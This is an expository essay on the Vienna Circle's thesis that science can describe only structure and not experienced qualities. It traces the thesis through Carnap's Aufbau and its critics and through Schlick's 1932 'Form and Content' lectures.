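# Whether science can describe only structure and not the nature of experienced qualities, from the Vienna Circle to structural realism

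## The claim of 1929 and the ideas behind it

The Vienna Circle was a group of philosophers, mathematicians and scientists who met in Vienna between 1924 and 1936 around the philosopher Moritz Schlick. They wanted to use modern logic to renew empiricism, the view that knowledge of the world comes only from experience. In 1929 the group presented itself to the public in a short programme, usually known as its manifesto. One paragraph of it concerns what science can describe.

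In *The Scientific Conception of the World*, Carnap, Hahn and Neurath (1929) assert that science can describe only the structure of objects, their "form of order", and never their "essence". They say that what people share through language is structural formulae, which hold the content of their common knowledge. Redness and pleasure, as somebody feels them, "are as such only experiences, not knowledge", and in their view physical optics has room only for what is "in principle understandable by a blind man too".

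The mathematician Hans Hahn, the social scientist Otto Neurath and the philosopher and logician Rudolf Carnap signed the preface to the 64-page pamphlet for the Ernst Mach Society, through which the Circle gave popular lectures. The title page names no author. In an editorial note to Neurath (1973), *Wissenschaftliche Weltauffassung*, Marie Neurath recorded that Otto Neurath wrote the text, that Hahn and Carnap edited it with him, and that they asked other members for comments and contributions. Herbert Feigl, a student of Schlick's, later mentioned himself and Friedrich Waismann in this connection, and Stadler, in *Text und Kontext des Logischen Empirismus*, counts Feigl as a co-author.

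Schlick was away at Stanford while his colleagues worked on the pamphlet. They dedicated it to him in thanks for turning down a chair in Bonn, but Stadler reports that he and the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein found its style too much like advertising. In 1930 Schlick published a short statement of his own. Yet the pamphlet's paragraph on structure closely resembles his writing. In his 1926 essay "Erleben, Erkennen, Metaphysik" (roughly "Experience, Knowledge, Metaphysics"), he had already used red, pleasure and the person born blind to illustrate what no description can convey. The surrounding pages, which plan a single system of all scientific concepts, owe more to Carnap, who had published such a system in 1928. Schlick's ideas probably reached the pamphlet through these colleagues, but the only evidence for this is the similarity between the texts.

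### Structure, isomorphism and intrinsic nature

A relation is anything that can hold between two or more things, such as being older than, standing next to or owing money to. One can write a relation down as a list of ordered pairs. If Anna is 70, Ben is 45 and Clara is 20, then "older than" among them is the list (Anna, Ben), (Anna, Clara), (Ben, Clara). Davos is roughly 1,560 metres above sea level, Innsbruck 570 and Vienna 170, so "higher than" among these towns is the list (Davos, Innsbruck), (Davos, Vienna), (Innsbruck, Vienna).

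Match Anna with Davos, Ben with Innsbruck and Clara with Vienna, and write *f* for the matching, so that *f*(Anna) is Davos. Then for any two of the people, *x* and *y*:

*x* is older than *y* if and only if *f*(*x*) is higher than *f*(*y*).

A one-to-one matching that preserves the relations in this way is an isomorphism. Three people can be paired with three towns in six ways, and only this one preserves the relations. The structure that the two groups share is the pattern of relations, which stays the same when one swaps the people for the towns and age for height. Three pairs can also form a different pattern. If Anna admires Ben, Ben admires Clara and Clara admires Anna, the pairs form a circle, and no one-to-one matching between a circle and a ranking is an isomorphism.

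The structure of a group of things depends on which relations one counts. Anna is 25 years older than Ben, and Ben is 25 years older than Clara, but the drop in altitude from Davos to Innsbruck is more than twice the drop from Innsbruck to Vienna. If one also counts the relation "this gap is as large as that one", the people and the places are no longer isomorphic.

The Vienna position is much more radical than it looks, because a purely structural account leaves out the particular relation along with the particular things. Someone who has only the bare pattern cannot tell whether it is a pattern of ages, altitudes or something else. The account therefore omits both what Anna is like and what being older consists in.

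The intrinsic nature of a thing is what it is like in itself, apart from its relations to other things. The manifesto calls this "essence", in scare quotes. Everyday examples of intrinsic nature tend to involve relations after all. That Davos consists of stone and timber may seem to have nothing to do with Innsbruck, but stone differs from timber in how its parts hold together and how it behaves under a saw, which are also relations. In the strict sense, intrinsic nature would be whatever remained after someone had listed every relation down to the smallest parts, and it is open to dispute whether anything would remain. Experienced qualities are the most tempting candidates. An experienced quality is what it is like to have an experience, such as seeing red, and the redness of a poppy as one sees it does not seem to be just a place in an order.

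### What the four assertions amount to

The restriction on description applies to every science, including history and economics as well as physics. A scientific account of Anna or Davos can describe only the pattern of relations in which they stand, not what they are in themselves.

Schlick argued for this restriction on language from the case of two people who look at the same red surface. Neither can compare the two experiences, but each can observe that the other consistently applies the word "red" to the same things. When they agree about colours, then, they agree about which things go together under one word and which go under different words. That sorting is a structure, and it would be the same even if their private experiences differed throughout in some systematic way.

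The words "as such" matter in the sentence about redness and pleasure. A person who sees red may learn something from it, for instance that the strawberries are ripe, and she can report that she sees red. The claim is only that having the experience is not already a piece of knowledge. It rests on a view of knowing that Schlick had worked out years before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moritz Schlick*, he took knowing to be the recognition of one thing as another. Someone might recognize a shape in the distance first as an animal, then as a dog, and then as her own dog Fritz. Physicists came to know light in the same way, first as a wave and later as an electromagnetic wave. Merely having a red patch in view involves no such recognition.

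Optics is the test case. A textbook describes red light by its wavelength, the angle at which a prism bends it and the materials that absorb it. A person blind from birth can follow the definitions, do the calculations and check the results with an instrument that reads its measurements aloud. If physical optics contains nothing else, sighted physicists can work more conveniently but don't understand it any better. The claim is about what a blind person could understand in principle, not what blind people actually learn about colour, which psychologists have since studied experimentally. It also covers only the physics of light and leaves open whether a blind person could understand everything in a psychology of seeing.

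### A science open to everyone

The paragraph closes the part of the manifesto that sets out the authors' general outlook. It serves the aim announced at the start of that part, a unified science that would bring the findings of all fields into one connected system. This aim led the authors to emphasize what different people can grasp in common and to seek a neutral symbolism free of the accidents of historical languages. The aim also had a political side. The Ernst Mach Society was to supply thinking tools for scholars and for anyone who took part in reshaping social life, and truths open only to people who had had the right inner experience would have been of little use for that.

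*The Scientific Conception of the World* applies this standard to mystics. It says that if a mystic reports experiences beyond all concepts, nobody can deny that he has them, but he cannot talk about them, because talking means bringing things under concepts. A person who sees red is in the same position with regard to the redness he experiences. But because nearly everyone has seen red, it is easy to suppose that the word "red" conveys the experience.

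Carnap and colleagues also needed the doctrine to explain how science could be shared if its concepts were based on private experience. As empiricists, they required that every scientific concept reduce, step by step, to concepts that refer to what is immediately given in experience. In the system they sketch, the lowest layer contains concepts of one individual's experiences and their qualities. The layers above contain physical objects, then other minds, and last the objects of social science. According to the paragraph on structure, only the arrangement of the experiences enters the system, so two people whose private qualities differ can construct the same system if their experiences are arranged alike. This does not establish that arrangement alone is enough to pick out the concepts of science, which Carnap had tried to show in detail.

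The manifesto also states that the scientific outlook "knows no unsolvable riddle". Redness as felt looks like a counterexample, because science cannot describe it. The reply has to be that no knowledge is missing, because redness as felt was never something that could be known. That reply is only as good as the account of knowledge behind it. If the account only stipulates how to use the word "knowledge", a critic can accept the usage and ask the same question in other terms.

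### Helmholtz, Poincaré and Hilbert

None of these ideas were new in 1929. The Vienna Circle's manifesto lists the writers its members mainly read, and three of those writers had developed earlier versions of them.

The physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz had argued in his *Handbook of Physiological Optics* (1856–1867) that sensations are signs of their external causes. A sign need not resemble what it stands for, any more than a name resembles its bearer, but regular changes among sensations reflect regularities among their causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Helmholtz later grew more cautious and came to think that the lawfulness of appearances does not warrant inferring a reality behind them. The physicist Max Planck, under whom Schlick took his doctorate, extended the sign theory from perception to physical theory. He held that physicists know the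 network of relations that connects things, but not the natures of those things.

Helmholtz held that we have sensations but know their causes in the outside world only by the order of those sensations. The manifesto extends this limit on knowledge to the sensations themselves, so that science describes their order and leaves out their qualities.

In *The Value of Science* (1905), the mathematician Henri Poincaré described science as a system of relations because it classifies together facts that appear separate. He rejected the complaint that a science of mere relations can have no objective value. He thought this reasoning was backwards, since only relations can be objective and it is pointless to look for objectivity in things considered in isolation. Readers often treat Poincaré as a forerunner of structural realism, the view that science gives us the real structure of an unobservable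 world. Holder (2022), in *Poincaré’s Radical Ontology*, disputes this reading of *The Value of Science* and argues that the book presents a structuralist kind of empiricism, in which even the existence of the external world is a convention. If Holder is right, Poincaré was closer to the Vienna authors than Planck was.

The technique came from the mathematician David Hilbert. His axioms for geometry state how points, lines and the relation "between" are connected, and the terms have no meaning beyond that. By one axiom, if B lies between A and C, then B also lies between C and A. By another, no more than one of three points on a line lies between the other two. Both remain true if "point" is read as "town" and "between" as "between in height". Defining terms only by their relations to one another is called implicit definition. Hahn, Neurath and the physicist Philipp Frank had discussed Hilbert's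 method in a Viennese café before the First World War, as Stadler recounts, and Schlick took it as proof that concepts wholly free of experienced content are possible.

In their pages on physics, Carnap and colleagues explain that a system of axioms describes reality only once one adds "coordinating definitions", which state what real objects the terms stand for. For example, a physicist might stipulate that the path of a light ray counts as a straight line. The theory then has testable consequences, and if it fails a test, the physicist may revise either the axioms or the coordinating definitions.

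The use of coordinating definitions seems hard to reconcile with the claim that science contains only structure. The axioms fit every isomorphic system equally well, so they cannot settle which system the physicist is talking about. The coordinating definitions settle it by attaching words to particular things in the world. On this account, a physical theory consists of a structure and a set of attachments, and it is far from clear that the attachments are structural too. The 1929 text contains both passages but does not discuss how they fit together.

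### Three theses

The slogan "only structure" can stand for at least three different claims:

- The communication thesis: people can communicate only structure.
- The knowledge thesis: people can know only structure.
- The existence thesis: only structure exists.

The existence thesis implies the knowledge thesis, because if only structure exists, there is nothing else to know. The converse does not hold, since there might be intrinsic natures that nobody can ever know. The link between communication and knowledge depends on an extra premise that Schlick states outright, namely that all knowledge is communicable and everything communicable is knowledge. Given that premise, the communication thesis and the knowledge thesis imply each other. Without it, one can hold that a sighted person knows what red looks like but cannot pass that knowledge on to a blind friend.

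*The Scientific Conception of the World* plainly asserts the communication thesis in its remarks on description and language. It also asserts the knowledge thesis by denying that redness and pleasure are knowledge, but it gives no separate argument for this thesis and seems to rely on something like Schlick's premise.

They do not assert the existence thesis, and by their own standard they could not. A few paragraphs earlier they reject both realism and idealism about the external world as meaningless because no experience could verify either. By the same standard, it is meaningless either to assert or to deny that there are hidden essences behind the structure. They do say that a thing counts as real for them when it has a place in the total structure of experience. This test sorts the real from the unreal within science, and one can apply it without any view on what the world is ultimately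 made of. Even this was not necessarily the settled doctrine of the whole Circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle* (2006) stresses how often its members disagreed and how quickly their central theses changed.

The argument against essences does not easily extend to experienced qualities. *The Scientific Conception of the World* can claim that science loses nothing by leaving out essences, since the word "essence" never had a use. It does not make this claim about redness. By calling redness an experience, it grants that redness occurs, but it still excludes redness from what a description can contain.

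## How Carnap rewrites science as statements of structure

The 1929 position depends on showing that structure alone can pick out the things scientists talk about. Carnap (1928) had tried to show this in *The Logical Structure of the World*. He argued that one can in principle turn every scientific statement into a statement only about structure, and must do so if science is to be objective.

### From "blue" to bare pattern

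A property description gives the properties of individual things, for example that Anton is 20 years old and tall and Berta is 21 and short. A relation description gives only the relations between things, for example that Berta is a year older than Anton. Their ages imply this difference but cannot be worked out from it alone, so a relation description can leave out information.

Carnap held that the goal of scientific theories is to describe only relations, not properties. His example is the word "blue" in physics. When physicists could only sort light by colour, they were describing its properties, which he took as a sign that their theory was unfinished. Once they had the wave theory, "blue" became an abbreviation for a rate of oscillation, which relates a wave to a clock. Physicists can still use the word for convenience, but they no longer need it.

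Carnap next removes the relations too and keeps only their formal features, such as symmetry and transitivity. A relation is symmetrical if it always holds in both directions, as "is a contemporary of" does and "is the father of" does not. A relation *R* is transitive if, for all *x*, *y* and *z*, whenever *x* has *R* to *y* and *y* has *R* to *z*, *x* also has *R* to *z*. "Is an ancestor of" is transitive, but "is a friend of" is not, because a friend of my friend may be a stranger to me. Such features can be stated in logical vocabulary alone, so we can say that ancestry is a transitive relation without using any word for ancestors.

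Carnap displays all the formal features of a relation at once by drawing a dot for each thing and an arrow for each pair of things that stand in the relation. Isomorphic relations have the same diagram, which does not show whether the dots stand for people or towns.

Carnap admitted that it seems paradoxical to say an empirical science describes only structure. Mathematicians can study a pattern without knowing what its dots stand for, but anyone who studies people or villages ought to know which of the two she is studying. He answered that the pattern itself can determine what each dot stands for, if it is irregular enough.

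### The unlabelled railway map

We usually explain what a name refers to either by pointing and saying "That is Mont Blanc" or by describing the thing as the highest mountain in the Alps. Carnap used a railway map to show that descriptions can identify things without anyone ever having to point, even though a description like this one contains another name, "the Alps", that needs explaining in turn.

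The map shows every station in the Eurasian network as a dot and the connections between them as lines, but it has no names, and its distances and shapes are unreliable. Someone who wants to name the dots therefore cannot identify the line across Siberia by its length, but she can look for the junctions where the most lines meet. Suppose there are twenty junctions with eight lines each. For each one, she counts the stations to the next junction along all eight lines. Two junctions are very unlikely to agree in all eight numbers, but if some do, she compares their neighbouring junctions, then the neighbours of those, through the whole network if necessary. Once she has named one dot, the others are easy, since only a few names are possible for the dots next to it.

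A much smaller network shows how the method works and how it can fail. Three branch lines leave a junction station, with one, two and three further stations on them. Each of the seven stations fits a description that no other station fits, such as "the middle station on the branch with three". If the railway closes the last station on the longest branch, two branches have two stations each. Swapping these two branches leaves the map unchanged, so no description in terms of rail connections can distinguish a station on one from the corresponding station on the other.

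In such a case Carnap would add further relations, each as another unlabelled diagram: roads, telephone lines, differences in population and climate, and finally historical connections. If two places still match on every relation known to science, he concludes that there is no objective difference between them. A traveller might protest that he is in one place and not the other. Carnap replies that a man just like him in the other place would be saying the same thing.

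Carnap adds that two such places would be identical in the strictest sense, but he postpones the justification. The claim is hard to accept, because if there is only one place, there is no second man to make the traveller's speech. His argument needs only the weaker conclusion that science could not distinguish the places.

Unlike Hilbert's axioms, Carnap's description of a station has to fit exactly one thing in the actual network, and whether it does is an empirical question. So to name the dots on the map, a person has to compare it with the real railways or with a second map that has the names on it. Carnap also presupposes that inspecting the country will settle whether a diagram represents roads or telephone lines. He therefore first claims only that a scientific statement can consist of a structure and a note of the domain it is about. He then argues that the note is superfluous, because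 all the sciences ultimately deal with one domain and every concept has its own place in it.

Michael Friedman, a historian of the philosophy of science, explains the point of this single domain with an example in *Carnap's Aufbau Reconsidered* (1987). The order of moments in time and the order of points on a line have the same structure, so nobody could tell them apart in isolation. But we can tell them apart within the whole of physics, because the line is part of a three-dimensional space and time is not.

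Like Schlick, Carnap thought that science could describe only structure because nobody can compare the private qualities of two people's experiences. He concluded that anything we can explain only by pointing at it is ultimately subjective. He thought Poincaré was right to look for objectivity in relations but should have gone further, to the structure of relations, because relations as we experience them also have a quality that nobody can communicate and their structure does not.

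### Building qualities out of similarity

The method is hardest to apply to experience itself, where it seems most natural to explain a word by pointing. Carnap started with whole momentary experiences rather than single sensations, such as a red spot at a certain place. Each experience contains everything that a person sees, hears and feels at one moment, including emotions. He took this from the Gestalt psychologists, who had found that the total impression comes first and that people arrive at separate sensations only by abstraction. These "elementary experiences" are units without parts or properties, so one can describe them only by listing the pairs that stand in some relation.

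Carnap's only basic relation is remembered similarity. It holds between an earlier experience *x* and a later experience *y* if the person compares a memory of *x* with *y* and recognizes that they are alike in some part. If we ignore which experience came first, we get a symmetrical relation of being alike in some part, or similarity for short. Carnap wanted to start from a list of similar pairs, which does not include the respects in which they are alike, and recover those respects from it.

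For this he used what he called similarity circles. A set *X* of experiences is a similarity circle if and only if

- every two members of *X* are similar to each other, and
- no experience outside *X* is similar to every member of *X*.

The circles are the largest groups whose members are all similar to one another. Suppose a person has three experiences. Experience 1 contains red, experience 2 contains red and a tone, and experience 3 contains only the tone. The list then has two pairs, 1 with 2 and 2 with 3. The set {1, 2} is a circle because its members are similar and experience 3 cannot be added, since it is not similar to 1. The set {2, 3} is a circle for the same reason, and there are no others. The circles can stand in for the two qualities because {1, 2} contains exactly the experiences with red and {2, 3} contains exactly those with the tone. Experience 2 belongs to both circles,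 and in that sense it has two components, although it entered the system as a unit.

Carnap called this procedure quasi-analysis because it lets us speak of components without taking anything apart. He compared it to hearing a chord. A trained listener hears the chord C–E–G as three tones, but only because they have heard many other chords containing C, E or G.

The procedure does not reveal which circle is red and which is the tone. If one swaps the words "red" and "tone" throughout the example, the list of pairs keeps the same form. Carnap makes the same point about a similar example with coloured objects, where one finds the right number of colour classes but has to give them arbitrary names. He recovers the existence of two respects of similarity and their distribution over the experiences, without using any information about what red looks like.

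In Carnap's full system, similarity is less strict than in this example. A dark blue in one part of the visual field also counts as similar to a light blue nearby, so each circle corresponds to a range of neighbouring qualities, and these ranges overlap. Carnap then needs another step to obtain single qualities, such as one shade of blue at one place. Roughly, he takes the largest groups of experiences that no circle divides into sizeable parts.

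### Goodman's objections

In *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman described two ways the procedure goes wrong. In one, experience 1 contains red and a tone, experience 2 contains the tone and warmth, and experience 3 contains warmth and red. Any two are similar, so {1, 2, 3} is the only circle, but no quality occurs in all three. The procedure therefore yields a quality that does not exist and omits red, the tone and warmth. Goodman called this the problem of imperfect community.

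In *Carnap's Logical Structure of the World*, Pincock also uses three experiences to explain the other problem, companionship. If red occurs in all three and the tone occurs only in 2 and 3, then {2, 3} should be a circle for the tone, but it is not, because experience 1 is similar to both members. Since the tone never occurs without red, the method does not pick it out as a separate quality.

| Experience 1 | Experience 2 | Experience 3 | Similar pairs | Circles |
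|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | red, tone | tone | 1–2, 2–3 | {1, 2}, {2, 3} |
| red | red | red | all | {1, 2, 3} |
| red | red, tone | red, tone | all | {1, 2, 3} |
| red, tone | tone, warmth | warmth, red | all | {1, 2, 3} |

No cleverer definition of a circle would be enough, as the last three rows of the table show. They describe three very different sets of experiences with the same list of similar pairs, so someone who has only the list cannot tell which set she is dealing with. The philosopher Thomas Mormann treats this as a case of empirical underdetermination, in which the data are compatible with several theories.

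Carnap had noticed such cases and called them unfavourable conditions. He wrote that they become less likely the more things one compares and the fewer qualities each has. He also claimed that where quasi-analysis fails, a real person's intuitive sorting of experiences would not lead to normal results either, but he left out the detailed investigation behind this claim for lack of space.

The reply about real people is somewhat plausible for companionship, since someone who has never heard a certain tone without seeing red might well fail to separate the two. It is much less plausible for imperfect community, since a person who sees red, hears a tone and feels warmth in different combinations would not normally conclude that all the experiences shared a further quality. The reply about likelihood also fits Carnap's system badly, because each whole momentary experience has a very large number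 of qualities, including sounds, feelings and a colour at every place in the visual field.

Adding more experiences does not necessarily help, either. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* amounts to adding three experiences to Goodman's case, one with only red, one with only the tone and one with only warmth. The circles for the three real qualities now appear, but {1, 2, 3} remains as a fourth. In this simple version of the procedure, further experiences cannot remove the false quality. The three original experiences will always be similar to one another, so some circle will contain all three, and that circle cannot represent a shared quality because no quality is common to all three.

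In 2007, Hannes Leitgeb worked out the exact conditions under which quasi-analysis succeeds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he co-wrote, his theorems imply that even people with realistic experiences would probably run into imperfect community, contrary to Carnap's hope that the bad cases were rare. But the theorems also show that the method works where the similarity relation has the right form. Bertrand Russell had defined a moment of time as a largest set of events that all overlap with one another. This works because time is a single line, so if three stretches of time overlap pairwise, some moment belongs to all three. Qualities do not lie on one line, so pairwise likeness does not guarantee a common quality.

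In a 1961 preface, Carnap conceded that the restriction to one basic relation was too artificial. He said he would now prefer to start with elements such as a certain kind of red at a certain place and time, and with several relations, including colour similarity. That avoids the problem with quasi-analysis, but it takes for granted the qualities that the original system was supposed to construct.

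### Vision as the sense with five dimensions

Even if quasi-analysis had worked, it would only have produced many unnamed qualities. Carnap also had to sort them into senses and identify each sense, again without pointing. He imagined someone doing this from the list of pairs alone, without being told which group of qualities is visual.

Carnap sorted qualities into senses by similarity. A chain of tones, each similar to the next, connects any two tones, but no such chain connects a tone to a smell. All the qualities connected by such chains form one sense. To identify each sense, Carnap counted the dimensions in which its qualities vary. Tones vary in two, pitch and loudness. Touch, warmth, cold and pain vary in three or four. Visual qualities vary in five: two for the place in the visual field and three for the hue, saturation and brightness of the colour there. Carnap therefore defined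 vision as the sense with five dimensions.

Carnap expected readers to object to defining vision as "the five-dimensional sense", since the number five has nothing to do with what is special about seeing. He agreed that it doesn't, but thought his kind of definition did not need to capture what is special about seeing. It only has to keep true statements true and false statements false when "the five-dimensional sense" replaces "vision". In 1961 he noted, however, that the definition depends on biological and psychological laws about people who are not colour-blind. For someone whose colours vary in only two dimensions, sight would be four-dimensional, and the dimension count might not distinguish it from touch.

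Carnap applied the same method within vision. He separated place from colour by using the fact that one place cannot have two colours in the same experience, whereas one colour can occur at two places. This yields a three-dimensional order of colours, comparable to the colour maps that psychologists now derive from measured similarity. As Friedman notes, green can be defined only once the system contains physical objects, when it can be defined as the colour of foliage.

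Goodman found a technical mistake in Carnap's definition of vision. The definition relied on the concept of dimension from topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with features that survive stretching and bending. Roughly, a surface has two dimensions because separating off a piece requires a cut along a line, and a line has one dimension because separating off a piece requires a cut at a point. A finite set of separate points needs no cut, so it has dimension zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aufbau* explains that every sense in Carnap's system has dimension zero, because he assumed that a person has only finitely many experiences. His definition therefore fails to distinguish vision from hearing or smell.

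In 2011 Leitgeb showed how to solve this problem with a different notion of dimension and different basic elements and relations. His solution suggests that Goodman found a fault in Carnap's tools rather than in the idea of identifying a sense by its structure. The problem of imperfect community is more serious, because the structure Carnap relied on does not contain the information he needed.

### Sense data or objectivity?

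For decades English-speaking philosophers saw a different purpose in the book. They thought Carnap wanted to translate all talk about the world into talk about sense data, the immediate contents of private experience, and so complete the programme of traditional empiricism. A. J. Ayer's *Language, Truth, and Logic* (1936) spread this reading before Carnap's book had been translated into English. W. V. Quine made the book his main example of such a reduction in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) and showed where the reduction fails. To construct physical objects, Carnap assigns colours to points in space and time so that the resulting world changes as little and as slowly as possible. These rules specify when to say that a quality is at a point, but they do not translate "is at" into the language of experience.

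Friedman accepted that the book contains a reduction of this kind and that it fails, but he denied that this was its main aim. Carnap worked out the construction of private experience in great detail and only sketched the physical world. If he had mainly wanted to reduce physical objects to sense data, he could have started with sense data and spent his effort on the physical objects. Carnap also insisted that one could just as well build a system on a physical basis, with electrons or points of space-time as the basic elements, and that such a system would suit empirical science better. He chose private experience as his basis because he wanted the order of definitions to follow the order in which people come to know things.

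According to Friedman, Carnap's real question was how knowledge that begins in private experience can be objective, and his answer was that it is objective only in its structure. This brings Carnap close to Kant and the neo-Kantians, who explained objectivity by the form of knowledge, though for Carnap that form is purely logical. On this reading, a concept gets its objective meaning from its place in the whole system, not from contact with what is given in experience. Alan Richardson developed this reading, and Pincock reports that it has largely displaced the older one.

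The older reading still has some support in Carnap's own words. In the 1961 preface he said the book's thesis was that all concepts can in principle be reduced to the immediately given, and that he had wanted to combine traditional empiricism with traditional rationalism. Pincock adds that Carnap's later replies to Goodman and Quine seem to accept their criticisms, though scholars disagree about whether he had changed his mind or was being polite. The two aims are compatible, and the book probably had both. But only the concern with objectivity explains why Carnap thought he had to replace even words for private qualities with structural descriptions.

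Which failure matters most depends on how one reads the book. If it is a reduction to sense data, the decisive gap is Carnap's failure to define "is at", which Quine pointed out. If it is a theory of objectivity, the problem is remembered similarity itself, as Friedman argues. Every other concept in the system is structural only in the sense that it can be defined from this relation by logic. The relation itself is not logical, and a reader has to know from her own experience what it is to find two moments alike. Carnap saw this and, in sections he told readers they could skip, tried to eliminate this last non-logical term as well.

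## What the Vienna Circle said about experienced qualities

Carnap had tried to replace even the words for private qualities with structural descriptions. Schlick agreed that a description contains only structure, but he thought that something also had this structure, and he spent years trying to explain why nobody could say what it was. Carnap and Neurath regarded his explanation as metaphysics. The manifesto's sentence about redness and pleasure hid this disagreement, which came into the open within about three years.

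Schlick had long distinguished knowing a thing from merely experiencing it. In 1926 he added that people can communicate what they know but not what they merely experience. At that time he still relied on Hilbert's implicit definitions to explain how language conveys structure. In 1927 Carnap argued that axioms don't define concepts and contain only variables, blanks that many different things can fill. Schlick probably accepted this, because implicit definition disappears from his later writings. He then needed another explanation, and he took much of it from Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), which treats a sentence as a picture that shares its form with the fact it depicts.

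Schlick presented the new account in three lectures, "Form and Content", at King's College London in November 1932. A posthumous 1938 edition used a later revision of the first lecture. Johannes Friedl and Heiner Rutte published the original version in Schlick's *Erkenntnistheoretische Schriften 1926–1936* (roughly "Epistemological Writings").

### How a sentence can tell us something new

Schlick begins by contrasting language with signals. He supposed that bees have a fixed stock of signals, perhaps one for honey and one for danger. An animal limited to such signals cannot report an event for which it has none, whereas people can report new events by rearranging old words. Anyone who understands "The ring is lying on the book" also understands "The book is lying on the ring", without having to learn its meaning. But if we turn the letter M upside down, the result means nothing until somebody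 gives it a meaning.

For Schlick, a message is conveyed by the arrangement of a material, and almost any material can be arranged. He could assign a letter to each of several positions of a chair in his room and then convey all of Shakespeare's plays by moving the chair. A sheet of music and a gramophone record look nothing alike but can express the same song. Schlick concludes that an expression repeats the structure of a fact in a different material.

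Schlick's main example is a green leaf on his desk. He can say that its colour is exactly like that of a leaf on the window sill, bluer than the blotting paper and darker than something he saw yesterday. We can test all of these statements, and together they place this green in the order of colours. Someone may still ask what occupies that place. Schlick calls it content, meaning whatever is left of an experience once its structure has been expressed, but he says that a listener learns nothing from the name.

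As with colours, we cannot explain joy to a person who has never felt it. Schlick gives the word "now" as another example. We can describe which events come earlier and which later, but that order is the same at every moment, so we cannot tell from it which moment is present.

Schlick denied that the impossibility of expressing content was a discovery. We know without any failed attempts that we cannot even try to explain green to a blind person, because expressing a thing differs from transporting it. If Schlick could move the greenness from his mind into ours, we would have the green itself and no description of it. Similarly, a picture has to differ from the original in some way, or it would be a second original. The sentence "Content cannot be expressed" is therefore a tautology, which only spells out what we mean by "content" and "express".

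But a tautology can't show that content exists. If we define a stowaway as a passenger who is not on the passenger list, it is a tautology that the list contains no stowaways, but we still don't know whether there are any on board. In the same way, the definition of content guarantees that descriptions leave content out, but not that there is anything to leave out. Schlick plainly believed that there was: "We do not deny content, we deny its communicability." That is a substantive claim, and he supports it only with examples, such as the blind man, which he expects everybody to accept.

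### Telephones, paint samples and the number ten

Next Schlick imagines telling someone by telephone that there is a green maple leaf on Schlick's desk, and asking him to fetch it. Light from the leaf has affected Schlick's eyes and brain, and he speaks. His voice changes the current in the wire, the listener's ear and brain respond, and the listener comes in and finds the leaf. The air, the wire and the nerves all express the fact as well as anybody's thoughts do, without anything in the wire having to be green.

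Schlick argues that a colour sample, like a description, communicates only structure. He imagines that he makes a note about the leaf and then, through some strange disease, forgets what green looks like. No words in the notebook can bring it back, but a patch of green paint apparently could. He admits that the patch presents him with a colour, but a spoken description also presents a listener with something, namely sound. He can learn about the leaf from the patch only if he assumes that they have the same colour. That assumption is a further claim, since the paint may have faded, and Schlick counts sameness as a matter of structure. Wittgenstein had made a similar remark about a cloth sample sent to show which colour someone wants, writing that the sample belongs to the language.

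Still, a person who looks at the patch gets something she lacked before. Schlick can allow this because he distinguishes communicating a content from producing one. He applies the distinction to poetry, saying that *King Lear* produces grief in the audience but does not state what grief is like any better than a scientific book does. His thesis concerns only what sentences state, so it allows words to affect people's experience in other ways.

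To show that structure can be communicated, Schlick imagines trying to tell the number ten to a being whose senses are entirely unlike his own. He tries various stimuli until it responds to one, then repeats that one ten times. Even if every stimulus gave the being two impressions, Schlick says, it would learn to count ten rather than twenty, because the impressions would always come in pairs and after a few trials it would treat each pair as a unit. He requires only that the same stimulus, in the same circumstances, always produce the same impression. He expects this to work for other structures too, because numbers can represent them. As a real case he mentions Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and became a writer.

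The example assumes that the being groups its impressions in the right way. Elsewhere in the lecture Schlick considers the row "oo ox xx", which is three groups of two if we go by the gaps and two groups of three if we go by the shapes. He concedes that we can speak of a thing's structure only relative to a more or less arbitrary interpretation. The Circle had discussed this point at a meeting on 12 February 1931. According to minutes that Friedl and Rutte quote, Hahn said that structure is something we construct, rather like the laws of physics. Schlick replied that structure, unlike a law of nature, does not depend on how much experience we have had. That seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Hahn. Further observation will not change the row of letters, but the row has no definite structure until somebody decides which features to count.

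Hahn also briefly discussed colour words in a 1933 lecture, "Logic, Mathematics and Knowledge of Nature". He says that we learn by a kind of training to apply the word "red" to some objects, and then agree to call all the others "not red". This account, which both Schlick and Carnap could have accepted, explains how people share the word but doesn't describe what red is like.

### Do two people see the same green?

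In 1932 Schlick called a common philosophical view "a frightful mistake", though he had once held much the same view. According to this view, two people who look at the same leaf probably have very similar experiences, since their eyes and nerves are similar, but nobody can be certain. One of them might even see red where the other sees green.

He argues from the principle that to understand a sentence is to know what would test it. We can test what other people see only by observing their reactions, including what they say. For example, we discover that a man is colour-blind when he responds in the same way to stimuli that other people tell apart. We learn that his system of colours contains fewer distinctions, which is a fact about its structure. We can test "We both see the same green" if it means that our reactions match, but if we insist that "green" stands for the content itself, nothing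 could count for or against the sentence, and it becomes meaningless.

So the claim that your content is the same as mine is neither true nor false. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis had called the question idle speculation, but Schlick thought this too weak because it suggests that there is an answer we can't reach. The argument also applies to a single person at different times. I cannot meaningfully say that the content of my experience of green is the same today as it was yesterday.

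Schlick's position depends on the principle about meaning, and is unstable even with its help. He sometimes writes that people's reactions reveal the structure of their experiences, as if the experiences existed behind the behaviour with a structure of their own. Elsewhere he writes that the question about the other person's green concerns only reactions. Friedl and Rutte note that these claims do not quite fit together. If reactions are only evidence of something further, it makes sense to ask about that further thing. But if the question is only about reactions, Schlick's view becomes that of Carnap and Neurath, and content plays no part in it.

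### Colouring in the outlines

The manifesto left unclear how a science of pure structure could be about the actual world, since axioms that fit one system fit every isomorphic system equally well. In his second lecture, Schlick answers that a system of axioms is an empty frame, which observation fills with content. Suppose a physicist looks through a telescope and sees a blue spectral line coincide with a black mark. She could not make this observation without the blue and the black in her field of vision, but her report that the line coincides with the mark conveys only the structure of what she saw. Readers fill in the report with contents of their own, and a deaf and blind scientist could fill it in with sensations of touch. Schlick compares this to a child colouring in outline drawings.

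Schlick disagrees with Carnap's 1928 book, in which structural descriptions were supposed to pick out their objects without relying on content. Schlick thinks that science needs content to be about anything, but that no scientific sentence can mention it.

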